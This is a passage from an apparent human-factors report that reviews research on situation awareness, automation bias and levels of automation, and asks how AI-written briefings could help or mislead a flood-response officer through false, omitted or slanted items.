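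These results count against the idea that supplied context must weaken understanding. The operators did not gather any of the readings themselves, and the arrangement of the readings affected how much they understood, specifically in situations with no written procedure. But the experiment compared three ways of supplying context and had no group of operators who collected their own readings, so it can't show whether a good display is better than a picture operators build themselves.

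The evidence is also limited. Six operators are too few to reliably detect an effect that appears in only one kind of scenario, and the expert who scored their work was watching them, so could presumably see which displays they had. Kwok (2007), *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, a thesis from the same research programme, also had six licensed crews and used three measures of awareness. She concluded only that operators new to the ecological displays reached levels comparable to those of operators with traditional ones. The findings may be compatible, because an average over all scenarios could hide a gain in a few of them, and Kwok expected awareness to improve with more training. *Integrated System Design* lists favourable controlled experiments from several other fields, including neonatal intensive care, aviation and military command.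 It aims to extend the method of analysis behind ecological design, so it is better evidence that the approach can work in many fields than of how often it does.

### Pictures held by a crew and its instruments

This report has so far assumed that the officer should have the picture of the situation in her own head. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and pilot, thought that one person's head was often the wrong place to look for it. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) treats the whole cockpit as the system that remembers, an approach known as distributed cognition.

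His example is an MD-80 airliner coming in to land. As the aircraft slows, the crew have to extend panels on the wings, called slats and flaps, to keep it flying. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. At 122,000 pounds, the minimum is 227 knots with everything retracted and 177 with the slats out, and the landing speed with full flaps is 128. About half an hour before landing, when there is little else to do, the pilot who is not flying finds the card for the current weight in a booklet, posts it where both pilots can see it, and reads the speeds aloud. Both pilots then set small markers, called speed bugs, at those speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials. Later, when they are much busier, the pilot flying can watch the needle approach a marker and call for the next setting without having to recall the speed.

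Hutchins rejects the usual description of the speed bug as a memory aid, because it does not improve the pilot's memory. It gives the pilot the easier task of judging whether a needle is near a marker, and the remembering is now spread across the card, the dials and the crew. Handling the cards and hearing the speeds may leave lasting memories, but Hutchins says he cannot know how good those are. His account is stylised, drawn from airline manuals and more than 100 flights as an observer, and he did not test the pilots. Still, it suggests how a good briefing system could help a flood room handle floods better without the officer in it knowing any more about rivers.

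Stanton and colleagues apply the same thinking to situation awareness. In their example, a firefighter inside a building reads a dangerous level on his gas analyser and decides to get out. The incident commander sees him pause in the doorway, realises something is wrong, and orders the crew back to their vehicles. The commander acts correctly without seeing the reading. On this view, each part of the system has the awareness its job requires, and giving everyone the same picture may be pointless or even unhelpful. People also need to know where to find the information they lack. The flood officer could leave the gauge data to the AI system, as long as she knew what it held and when to ask.

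Stanton and colleagues, adapting Endsley's three-level definition, say the gas analyser has situation awareness, at least in the sense that it holds relevant information. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley reviews distributed situation awareness and other rival accounts, and argues that the criticisms of her own model rest on misunderstandings. For example, she denies that it puts awareness strictly in the head. Critics have answered that her diagram still reduces the whole environment to a single arrow leading into a box. Flach (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, prefers to treat mind and situation as one interacting system.

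Endsley's definition seems to give the better answer about the analyser, because a device that compares a reading with a preset threshold doesn't comprehend what the reading means for anyone's goals. Stanton and colleagues concede much of this when they qualify their claim. If any device that holds relevant information counts as aware, then a database that contains the height at which the riverside road floods is aware of that height. In the flood case the system held that information, but nobody connected it with the deadline, so no one in the room understood the situation.

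The distributed view remains useful for other questions, such as whether information reaches the people who need it. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2017) concluded in *State-of-science* that models of individuals, teams and whole systems suit different problems. *Distributed situation awareness* (2022), a tribute to Stanton's work, argues that the distributed model has become more relevant to modern systems. An agency planning its flood response might reasonably start with the whole system, but it would still need to know what the officer understands, because her understanding may be what prevents a wrong picture from leading to a bad decision.

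### Who notices when the shared picture is wrong?

In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, Hutchins remarks that modern flight decks are easy to use when everything goes right, but that automated ones make new kinds of problems possible when things go wrong. Even speed bugs, the simple markers pilots set before landing, show why a shared picture can be hard to correct. Each pilot compares his markers with the other pilot's and with the card they were set from. This catches a carelessly set marker but not the wrong card, because both pilots' markers will match it. Finding that error requires comparing the weight printed on the card with the weight on the fuel panel a few inches above. Hutchins notes that this is easy, but he suspects that the number of extra checks depends on how much time the pilots have and whether they feel that things are going well. When a mistaken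 picture is consistent, pilots have little reason to feel that anything is wrong.

The same thing could happen in the flood room on a larger scale. Suppose three people check the riverside road separately, and each has a one in ten chance of wrongly reporting it open. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong one time in a thousand. If the police, the bus company and the flood officer all take the road's status from the same AI briefing, they will all be wrong whenever the briefing is, which might be one time in ten. The officer could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation and become more confident.

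Stanton and colleagues hold that one part of a system can make up for lost awareness in another, as when the analyser alerts a firefighter who hadn't noticed the gas. That works if the other part has a separate source of information. Software can check for some conflicts, for instance by comparing the briefing with police reports, but designers have to anticipate which ones to look for. Somebody has to notice the others and understand enough to realise that they matter. Sharing awareness between people and machines doesn't remove the need for that person, and it may make it less clear who it should be.

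The frigate's officer of the watch partly solves this problem. He stands on the bridge, keeps a visual lookout and controls the ship while the operations room works from its screens. He can overrule the operations room's manoeuvring orders if he thinks they are dangerous. The crew at the low point of the riverside road could play the same role for the flood officer if they had the authority to turn the buses back.

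## What do experiments find when a machine gathers the information and a person decides?

Researchers compared unaided people with people helped by machines long before software could write a briefing. The machines diagnosed faults, identified aircraft, advised on navigation or carried out the steps of a procedure, and most of the people were students at a simulator. None of these machines closely resembles a language model that condenses forty reports into four lines. But the experimenters varied how much of the work the machine did, and a flood agency faces the same choice when it decides whether its system should list facts, explain them or recommend when to evacuate. Some experimenters also gave people wrong information or switched the machine off to see how well they coped.

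### Navigating with an expert system

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied the out-of-the-loop problem with a navigation task. They compared five ways of dividing decisions between a person and an expert system, a program that applies rules meant to capture a specialist's judgment. The person decided unaided, or the system gave advice, acted once the person agreed, acted unless the person objected, or decided by itself. Then the expert system failed, and people had to make the decisions themselves.

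People who had relied on the system were slower to decide after it failed, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. They perceived the basic facts about as well as people who worked by hand, but understood less of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris considered whether people had monitored less carefully or received poorer feedback, but thought the most likely cause was that they were taking information in passively instead of actively working things out.

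Critics of supplied context would expect this pattern, since an operator can have the facts in front of her and still understand less because a machine did the thinking. However, the expert system also took over some or all of the choice of what to do, so the experiment mainly shows how automating decisions affects people. The flood officer with a four-line summary still has to make the decision, which may keep her thinking.

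In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber used a dynamic control task, in which the situation keeps changing while the operator works. Awareness tended to improve as the computer did more, the opposite of what Endsley's earlier experiment found. This conflict makes it hard to generalise, though the change of task is one obvious explanation. People also found the work harder with more automation, and how well they took over after a failure barely depended on how automated their system had been.

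### Status displays and recommendations

Crocoll and Coury (1990) examined whether a machine should describe the situation or recommend what to do about it, using an air-defence task in which people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Some participants received status information about a target, and others received a recommendation. The aid was sometimes wrong, and wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information.

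In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested 27 commercial pilots in a flight simulator. Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back. Either can make the aircraft stall, but the two stalls require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make things worse. Each pilot flew 20 approaches with icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, and nine had a command display that also recommended a response.

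Both displays helped pilots handle the icing when the information was accurate, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid. The drop in performance was largest with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Many pilots followed the display even though they could feel the aircraft behaving in ways that contradicted it.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That seems reasonable, but wrong status displays were still harmful, though less so than wrong command displays. A trained pilot who believes that the ice is on the tailplane knows what to do next, so a false diagnosis can lead her to the wrong action almost as surely as a false instruction. A flood officer who reads "the rise comes from a reservoir release upstream" may be in a similar position. If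 she believes it, she will probably expect the river to stop rising when the release ends, even though nobody has told her what to do.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found much the same in a simulated command and control task. They compared an aid that only organised information with three that also helped, to different extents, to select an action. All four improved decisions when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, people made worse decisions than they did unaided, and the decline was largest when the aid had recommended one specific option.

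In three experiments with different tasks, wrong recommendations therefore harmed people's performance more than wrong information did. But the experimenters scored what people did, so we can learn less from the results about what people understood.

### Finding a fault or being told what it is

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the experiment that comes closest to comparing context people build themselves with context supplied to them. In it, 56 engineering students looked after the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. The system normally kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits automatically, but occasionally a valve stuck or leaked, or a sensor failed. The student then had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair, which took a minute,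 while controlling the affected part by hand.

The students worked in one of four conditions. In the first, they had no aid and had to diagnose the fault themselves. The readings they needed were hidden, and clicking on one showed it for ten seconds, so they had to decide which to open and piece the evidence together. In the second, an automated aid named the fault and left the rest to the student. In the third, the aid also listed the actions to take. In the fourth, it also carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. Students with an aid could open the same readings, and checking a diagnosis took two to four readings for most faults. All the students also had side tasks, such as recording the carbon dioxide level every minute, so checking took time away from other work.

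While the aids worked, they improved performance on the main and side tasks, and students reported less workload. The benefits depended on how much the aid did. After the aid stopped working, only the students who had used the most automated version had trouble going back to manual control. Being told what was wrong with the capsule did not noticeably impair students' ability to find faults themselves afterwards.

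This is the best evidence in this group that a person can receive a ready-made diagnosis without performing worse when the machine breaks down. But the participants were students who had just learned to do the job by hand, so it is weak evidence about an officer who has not read a raw gauge for two years.

The result for checking was less favourable. Students checked carelessly and followed wrong diagnoses to a similar extent with all three aids, including the one that only named the fault. Manzey and colleagues had expected both problems to worsen as the aid took over more of the task. In earlier experiments on the same simulated system, between 21% and 75% of participants had followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not opened all the readings needed to check it. Leaving the choice of action to students was evidently not enough to make them test the diagnosis they were given.

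### How the results look when pooled

Most of these experiments were small, and their results conflict. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) therefore pooled 18 of them, dating from 1990 onwards, in a meta-analysis that has influenced much of the later debate. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, which give the size of a difference on a common scale, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks instead.

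Within each experiment, the meta-analysts ranked the systems by degree of automation, with working by hand at the bottom. They then ranked the same systems by how well people had performed with them, giving two systems different ranks only if the original experimenters had found a statistically significant difference. They ranked the systems on awareness and workload in the same way.

Next they measured how closely the two rankings matched with a statistic called Kendall's tau. To calculate it, one takes every possible pair of systems in an experiment and checks whether people performed better with the more automated of the two. Let C be the number of pairs in which they did, D the number in which they performed worse, N the total number of pairs and U the number of pairs that did not tie on performance. Then

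τ = (C − D) / √(N × U)

This version of tau adjusts for ties, and the published values are consistent with it. Suppose an experiment compares three aids and then switches them off. People who used the most automated aid then do worse than the other two groups, which do equally well. Of the three pairs of aids, two show worse performance with more automation and one is tied, so tau is −2/√(3 × 2), or about −0.82. If performance had fallen with each increase in automation, tau would be −1. When no two systems differed, the meta-analysts entered tau as zero.

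Finally, they averaged tau over all the experiments that measured the same thing and tested whether the average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted.

Performance in routine conditions tended to improve with the degree of automation, with an average tau of +.51 over 16 experiments. Performance after a breakdown tended to get worse (−.34 over nine experiments), and so did situation awareness (−.29 over 11). People also tended to report less workload, though those results were very mixed. Researchers call the overall pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

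These averages show how consistently the results point in one direction. They don't show how large the effects are, because a small but statistically significant improvement receives the same rank as a large one. A real difference counts as a tie if the experiment was too small to detect it. Every experiment has equal weight, however many people took part.

The awareness result is the most relevant to an officer's understanding, but it is fragile. Five experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no difference, and two found that it rose. The average effect only just reached statistical significance on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would have been reasonable, since awareness rose in two of the experiments. It gives a p-value of about .10, which most researchers would not count as significant. The meta-analysts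 advise caution about this result.

It is also unclear how much of the result concerns understanding, because the meta-analysts counted errors of omission and commission as losses of awareness, along with low self-ratings and poor answers to questions asked while the task was paused.

### Does trouble begin with the recommendation?

The meta-analysts' best-known conclusion is that people become much more vulnerable to failures when a machine starts choosing actions for them. They suggested the generation effect as a reason. Six of the 18 experiments compared a system that analysed information with one that also selected an action. In these six, the average tau rose to +.68 for routine performance and reached −.90 for performance after a breakdown.

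The results of the individual experiments don't support the strong conclusion that a machine can safely do all the analysis as long as a person makes the choice. For the flood agency, that conclusion would mean that a summary or a diagnosis carries little risk and that only a recommended evacuation time needs care.

Four of the six are the experiments with aircraft identification, icing, command decisions and the space capsule. The other two are by Cummings and Mitchell (2007), whose participants scheduled the work of several drones, and Reichenbach and colleagues (2011). The meta-analysts' values of tau for each are as follows.

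| Experiment | Routine performance | Performance after a breakdown | Situation awareness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crocoll and Coury | +.71 | no figure | no figure |
| Sarter and Schroeder | +1 | no figure | no figure |
| Rovira and colleagues | +.84 | no figure | no figure |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | no figure | 0 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Manzey and colleagues | +.91 | −.82 | −.71 |

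Only two of the experiments have a figure for performance after a breakdown, so the −.90 is an average of two numbers. The same three researchers, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, ran both experiments. Their agreement is much weaker support for a general rule than agreement between six independent teams would be. (The six figures for routine performance average +.74, slightly more than the +.68 in the meta-analysis, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.)

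In the capsule experiment, students had trouble taking over if their aid had carried out the actions for them. An aid that recommended actions and left students to perform them did not cause the same trouble, so here too the harm did not begin when the aid went from analysis to recommendation. If this result is typical, practice at carrying out the work may matter more than who chose the action, and a recommendation to start the evacuation at 18:45 might harm the officer's later performance no more than a diagnosis would.

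The meta-analysts didn't report an average for awareness in these six experiments. Three of them have a figure for awareness, and those three average −.24, slightly closer to zero than the −.29 for all 11 experiments that measured it. So there is no sign that awareness falls more steeply once a machine begins to recommend actions, but three experiments are too few to rule it out.

The capsule experiment's awareness figure suggests that the loss may begin earlier. With four conditions, tau is −.71 if people working by hand do best and the three aids tie. It would also be −.71 if only the most automated aid did worse than the rest, but that does not fit well with the finding that all three aids led to similar lapses in checking. The first pattern is therefore more likely, and it would mean that the aid that only diagnosed faults already produced the whole loss. Part of the loss could come from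 how the meta-analysts counted awareness, since students without an aid had no wrong diagnosis to follow and so could not make that error.

Wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information in the experiments with aircraft, icing and command decisions. This is the better reason for an aid to stop short of a recommendation, and it also fits AI briefings better than the results about breakdowns do. When an aid breaks down, the operator usually knows that she has to take over. A system that summarises reports will probably be wrong much more often than it is unavailable, and the officer may not notice the error.

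### Do the results hold for professionals?

Many engineers would object that laboratory experiments on students reveal little about a control room. Jamieson and Skraaning make this case against the meta-analysis in detail in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. The participants were students in 14 of the meta-analysis's 18 experiments. In another, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Only two experiments, one with air traffic controllers and one with airline pilots, clearly gave participants a task close to their own job.

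The few experiments without students don't show the lumberjack effect. Three of them measured awareness, and all three found zero correlation between awareness and automation. The average correlation in the other eight experiments is −.40. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers tested performance after a breakdown, and it found no difference either. Some of these experiments may have been too small to detect an effect, but they provide little basis for a prediction about professionals.

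In their own experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning had licensed nuclear operators work through complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire control room. They compared four levels of procedure automation. The operators' awareness rose with the level of automation, although they might have been expected to learn less about the plant as the computer did more. The effect was large. Automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness after allowing for other effects in the analysis. Routine performance and reported workload didn't change.

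Awareness may have improved because the computer handled the steps of the procedure, leaving operators more time to watch the plant. Licensed operators also know what the plant should be doing, unlike students with a few hours of training. If this explanation is right, an experienced flood officer might benefit from automation that confuses a newcomer. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include newcomers.

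Their doubts also had a longer history. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, the slides for a talk by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), lists simulator studies of automation from 1997 onwards and describes four of them as steps on "the road to disillusionment". The two researchers came to suspect that the concept of levels of automation is itself faulty, and that better data won't fix it. A real plant has many separate automatic devices, and people often have to guess whether one combination is more automated than another. Several airlines adopted policies that arranged cockpit automation in fixed levels, then abandoned them for a similar reason. Pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in combinations that can't be ranked from least to most automated.

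A modern AI system is at least as hard to classify. The same program might list river levels at 14:00, explain the rise if the officer asks, and propose an evacuation time if she asks for one. The level of automation then depends on her questions, so an agency can't set it just by choosing a product.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning presented an experiment with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator as a direct test of the lumberjack effect. Several of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, including Wickens and Onnasch, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They accepted in the title that the degree of automation (DOA) had no effect, but denied that the experiment tested their prediction fairly. They raised five objections about the simulation, the measures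 and the interpretation of the results. Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The lumberjack effect is a trade-off in which automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. In the nuclear simulator figures that Jamieson and Skraaning gave before publication, automation made no difference to routine performance, and they listed no result for taking over after a breakdown. A defender of the effect can say that the operators never relied on the automation enough to be hurt by losing it. A sceptic can answer that if expert operators get no measurable benefit from automation on realistic tasks, a theory about what they give up for that benefit has little use in their control room.

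The awareness result is harder to explain away. Wickens and colleagues expect awareness to fall as automation rises, but it rose in the one experiment where licensed operators did their own job in a complete control room. That experiment covered only automated procedures, and the operators had already spent years learning the plant, but it is enough to show that more automation doesn't always reduce awareness. The meta-analysts have since acknowledged that they had very few studies of real operators in complex settings.

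### Explanations and handovers in a cockpit task

More recent research has started to vary how a machine takes over work, as well as how much. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 qualified U.S. Army aviators on a computer task with four parts that compete for attention, a standard laboratory substitute for the demands of flying. A program estimated each aviator's workload and could take over part of the task when the workload grew too high.

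The experimenters varied whether the display showed what the automation was doing and why, and whether the automation needed the aviators' agreement before each handover. Each aviator completed four sessions, one for each combination. The experimenters measured awareness partly with SAGAT's freeze questions.

The researchers expected the more informative display to reduce workload, but it increased it, and the aviators became less efficient at managing the parts of the task. They also understood and anticipated events better when the display did not show the automation's reasons. Aviators who had agreed to a handover kept a better understanding of the task through the change than those who had it imposed on them. The type of handover accounted for 58% of the relevant variation in comprehension, compared with 29% for the type of display.

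The extra information was about the automation, and it took up attention that the aviators needed for the task, so these results don't mean that explanations reduce understanding in general. A flood officer with ten minutes to spare might learn a great deal about her problem from an explanation of how the river affects the road, but she could have too little time for an account of how the system ranked her forty reports. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding details about the automation by default and letting pilots call them up when they want.

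The effect of consent may be easier to transfer to AI briefing systems. An aviator who agrees to hand over part of a task has to notice what state it is in, and she knows when she stopped being responsible for it. An automatic handover can interrupt her in the middle of something else. These systems rarely mark the handover. An officer who starts reading summaries may gradually stop reading the underlying reports without ever deciding to let the system read them for her.

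## What happens when the supplied picture is wrong, selective or slanted?

An officer who has stopped reading the underlying reports depends on her briefing, which can mislead her in three ways. It can include a false item, such as a road listed as open after the police have closed it. It can leave out an item that matters, as the four-line summary left out the height at which the riverside road floods. It can also be slanted, meaning that the items are all true but their selection, order or wording suggests a conclusion the full set of reports wouldn't support.

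A false item is easier for the officer to catch than a missing one, because she can check it against other information. If her screen wrongly shows the road as open, that may conflict with a police report, a telephone call or what she remembers of earlier floods. If the road's status is missing, she will notice only if she already expects to see it.

Slant is harder still to detect, because if the officer phones people to confirm each sentence, she will find that each one is true and may trust the conclusion more. Slant overlaps with omission, since leaving things out is the easiest way to slant a summary. But a system can also omit reports at random without favouring any conclusion, or slant a summary that omits nothing by putting the alarming reports at the top of a long page.

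### Three true reports out of six

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 20% chance that the embankment will give way before the water reaches the top. Six reports then come in. Each has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of receiving such a report if the embankment will fail, divided by the probability of receiving it if the embankment will hold. Ratios above 1 make failure more likely, and ratios below 1 make it less likely.

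| Report | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- |
| A patrol sees water seeping out at the foot of the embankment | 3 |
| A farmer finds a fresh crack along the top | 3 |
| The ditch behind the embankment has turned muddy | 2 |
| An engineer inspects the weakest stretch and finds it firm | 1/4 |
| Pressure sensors inside the embankment give normal readings | 1/3 |
| A drone survey finds no bulge on the landward side | 1/2 |

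We assume that the reports are independent, meaning that one report doesn't make another more likely among embankments that will fail or among those that will hold. The officer can then multiply her starting odds by all the ratios. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

With all six reports, the odds are 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.1875, which is a probability of about 16%.

The first three only: 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 4.5, which is a probability of about 82%.

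After reading all six reports, the officer is slightly less worried than when she started. If she read only a summary of the first three, she would probably order an evacuation at once, even though every sentence in it was true. A summary of only the last three would lower her estimate of the risk to about 1%.

She would be wrong to assume the three reports are a fair sample, because the same text on her screen can support different estimates depending on how the system chose it. If the system sent her the three newest reports regardless of their content, 82% would be a reasonable estimate until she could read the others. But suppose she knows that six reports came in, and that the system forwards every alarming report and no reassuring ones. She can then infer that the other three were reassuring, though not how strongly. If she gives each of them a ratio of 1/2, her estimate falls to 36%.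 At 1/3 it falls to 14%, and at 1/4 to 7%.

She also needs to know how many reports the system chose from. Suppose each patrol post has a 30% chance of reporting something alarming if the embankment is going to fail, and a 10% chance if it is going to hold. If her estimate again starts at 20%, three alarms from three posts would raise it to 87%, while three alarms from ten posts would raise it to 54%. Three alarms from 30 posts would lower it to less than 1%, because a sound embankment would produce about three alarms from that many posts anyway.

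A picture can be slanted without anyone intending it. An officer might sensibly tell her system to report anything worrying. If three of six reports are alarming, it will send her those three and leave out the rest. She can allow for this if she remembers the instruction and can see how many reports there were in total. But if the system learned what to include from earlier briefings, there may be no rule that anyone could tell her.

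### Events that no alarm announces

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment on what people miss when a machine usually directs their attention. Eighty students worked on a simple flight simulation. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction about another six. Students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

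Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it, although both groups had the same gauges and map. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though the gauges or map contradicted them. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

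False items therefore caused more errors than missing ones in this experiment. But students could still see an event the aid had missed by looking at the gauges or the map. An officer whose briefing leaves out the height at which the road floods may have no other screen that shows it.

A follow-up experiment with 144 students gives better evidence that the two faults need different remedies. Some students learned in training that people tend to follow wrong instructions from such aids and to miss events the aids don't announce. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Working with a partner rather than alone didn't reduce either kind of error. Neither did telling students they must verify every instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one.

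A likely explanation is that a wrong instruction arrives at a definite moment, which can remind a student to check the gauge. When the aid fails to announce an event, nothing prompts a check, so the student has to watch constantly. The students took part for course credit and no real aircraft was at risk, so the rates may not apply to professionals, but the two tasks would still differ in this way.

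An accurate cue can also make people miss something more important. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) had eight civilians and eight military personnel search computer-generated hills for tanks, soldiers and land mines. For half the targets, an arrow showed which way to look and turned into a frame once the target was in view. Some scenes also contained a nuclear device, which participants were supposed to report before anything else.

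The arrow helped people find the targets it pointed to, but drew their attention away from the nuclear device. The researchers call this cognitive tunnelling. Participants also found expected targets more easily than unexpected ones, regardless of priority, so they would probably have missed some devices even without the arrow. They noticed the device more often when the symbols were attached to places in the scene than when the symbols stayed in the middle of the display. *Target cuing in visual search* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1999) examined the same two influences, expectation and symbol placement, in two further experiments.

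A flood briefing might have a similar effect if it highlighted a true report about the care home and placed a report of a reservoir release lower on the page. The comparison is loose, because people searching a landscape have to find things quickly, while the officer can go back to a list. Horrey, Wickens and colleagues, in *Supporting Situation Assessment through Attention Guidance and Diagnostic Aiding*, treat highlighting information and interpreting it as separate kinds of help, each of which can improve or impair judgment. The arrow was accurate and offered no interpretation, so a system can mislead people just by directing their attention.

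### Evidence that pilots remembered but never saw

A false item can also affect what people think they have checked. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots used to electronic cockpits fly simulated flights in which automated systems sometimes failed or gave misleading information. One problem was an engine fire that wasn't real. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) recounts that pilots justified shutting down the engine by recalling several confirming indicators that had not been there.

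Mosier calls this phantom memory. The pilots seem to have remembered what a real fire would have looked like. They may have formed the false memory in the cockpit, or afterwards, when they had to explain what they had done. A pilot who had wrongly diagnosed a fire without any automation might have filled in the same details, so we can't attribute the false memory entirely to the automation. But the finding casts doubt on the obvious safeguard of asking the officer whether she checked. She might honestly remember seeing rainfall figures that supported the briefing's explanation of the flood, even if nobody had sent her any.

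Pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or they may have felt accountable because they were already careful people.

Mosier distinguishes coherence, which means that the indications agree with one another, from correspondence, which means that a judgment matches the world. She argues that pilots in a modern cockpit mostly reach correspondence through coherence. The instruments are very reliable, so if they agree with each other and with the stage of the flight, the picture is probably right. Errors tend to come from overlooking a disagreement. Before an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, its pilots apparently meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The system was in a different mode, so their setting produced a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, which looks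 very similar on the panel, and they flew into a mountain.

Coherence is much weaker evidence in an AI briefing, because a system can make a set of reports agree by leaving out the ones that conflict. The three alarming reports about the embankment, for example, are all consistent with one another. Mosier complains that decision aids often show only what their designers considered necessary, so people can't find the data they need to check whether the picture is consistent. Even in a cockpit, coherence isn't always enough. Mosier gives the example of a landing in which every instrument agrees but a truck is stalled on the runway.

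Pilots do respond to conflicting information when they can see it. In a 2007 experiment by Mosier and others, pilots checked more indicators and took longer to reach a diagnosis when the indicators disagreed. But when they had to hurry, they searched less thoroughly and their diagnoses were less accurate. An officer may therefore be least likely to check the information behind her briefing late in the afternoon, when her deadline is closest.

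### How an early suggestion affects the search

A decision aid can influence people even when it hides nothing from them. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots four flights with bad weather ahead and asked what each aircraft should do. Ten pilots sketched new routes on a map, and a computer worked out the fuel and time for each. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain, then ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had all these tools, but the computer also showed them a suggested route at the start. All 30 pilots could look at the same maps of storms, winds and turbulence.

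On the first flight, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way and all 30 pilots went north of it. Four of the ten pilots who could only sketch also worked out a southern route in detail, which none of the other 20 did. Eighteen of those 20 took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storm, while six of the ten sketchers stayed farther away.

Layton and colleagues traced the difference to how the pilots worked, and didn't think it explained much to say that pilots trusted the computer too much. A sketcher had to build his route one leg at a time, so he zoomed in on the point where it could turn back towards the destination and saw how little room he would have if the storm moved. Most pilots who received a complete route looked at it on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine.

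All the routes chosen on that flight were reasonable, but on the third flight the computer suggested a poor one. The program treated forecasts as certain, so it sent the aircraft between two severe storms that might grow together. Four of the ten pilots who saw this suggestion at the start accepted it. Three of the ten who could ask the computer for a route chose the same one, as did one of the ten sketchers. These groups are small, and the difference between four out of ten and one out of ten could easily be chance (exact test, p ≈ .30).

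The early suggestion didn't make pilots consider fewer alternatives on this flight. Nine of the ten who received it worked out more than one route around the weather in detail, compared with five of the sketchers. Several pilots with the suggestion found the better route to the west but rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence near the end. They then went back to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the forecast around it was. One pilot later told the researchers that he preferred the route he had rejected.

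Pilots thus treated the suggestion as the default and kept it when they found faults in the alternatives. The same could happen with an explanation. Suppose the briefing opens by attributing the flood to rain in the hills. The officer considers a reservoir release, finds one fact that doesn't fit, and returns to the rain. She has considered both explanations but tested only the reservoir release. The effect may be smaller when a briefing only puts one explanation first, because a suggested route is closer to a recommendation than most briefings are.

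### Why an accurate AI summary can still mislead

None of these aids wrote prose. A language model that condenses forty reports into four lines can state something false, leave something out or slant what it includes, and an omission can also turn a true report into a false claim. Suppose a patrol finds no seepage between the bridge and the pumping station, but the model leaves out the location and writes only "no seepage found". The officer may now believe that the whole embankment is dry, which nobody reported. Short summaries are prone to this kind of overgeneralisation because qualifications take up space.

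Testing such a summary for accuracy mostly reveals false items. A checker looks in the reports for support for each sentence, which should expose an invented road closure and might expose the missing limits on the patrol. But if the summary leaves out a report entirely, there is no sentence to check. To find omissions, the checker has to start from the reports, decide which ones bear on the decision, and see which are missing. This takes longer, and people may disagree about which reports matter.

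Detecting slant requires a test on readers. One group could read all the reports and another only the summary, and both could then estimate the chance that the embankment will fail. In the invented example, careful readers of the six reports would answer 16% and careful readers of the three-report summary 82%, yet an accuracy checker would find nothing wrong with that summary. A single lopsided summary might be bad luck, so testers would also need many incidents to see whether the system regularly drops reassuring reports and so keeps misleading readers in the same direction.

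Given the experiments on cues and suggested routes, such summaries would probably shift people's judgments. Those experiments can't show how large the shift would be or how often a current model omits something important, because both depend on the model, its instructions and the kind of reports it receives.

### People also select and slant

People who gather information for themselves leave things out too. On the second flight in the experiment by Layton and colleagues, pilots could pass north of a storm with a tailwind or south of it with a headwind. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three sketchers had not looked at the winds. Nineteen of the 20 pilots who had more help from the computer went north. Many of them hadn't looked at the winds either, but the computer had taken the winds into account.

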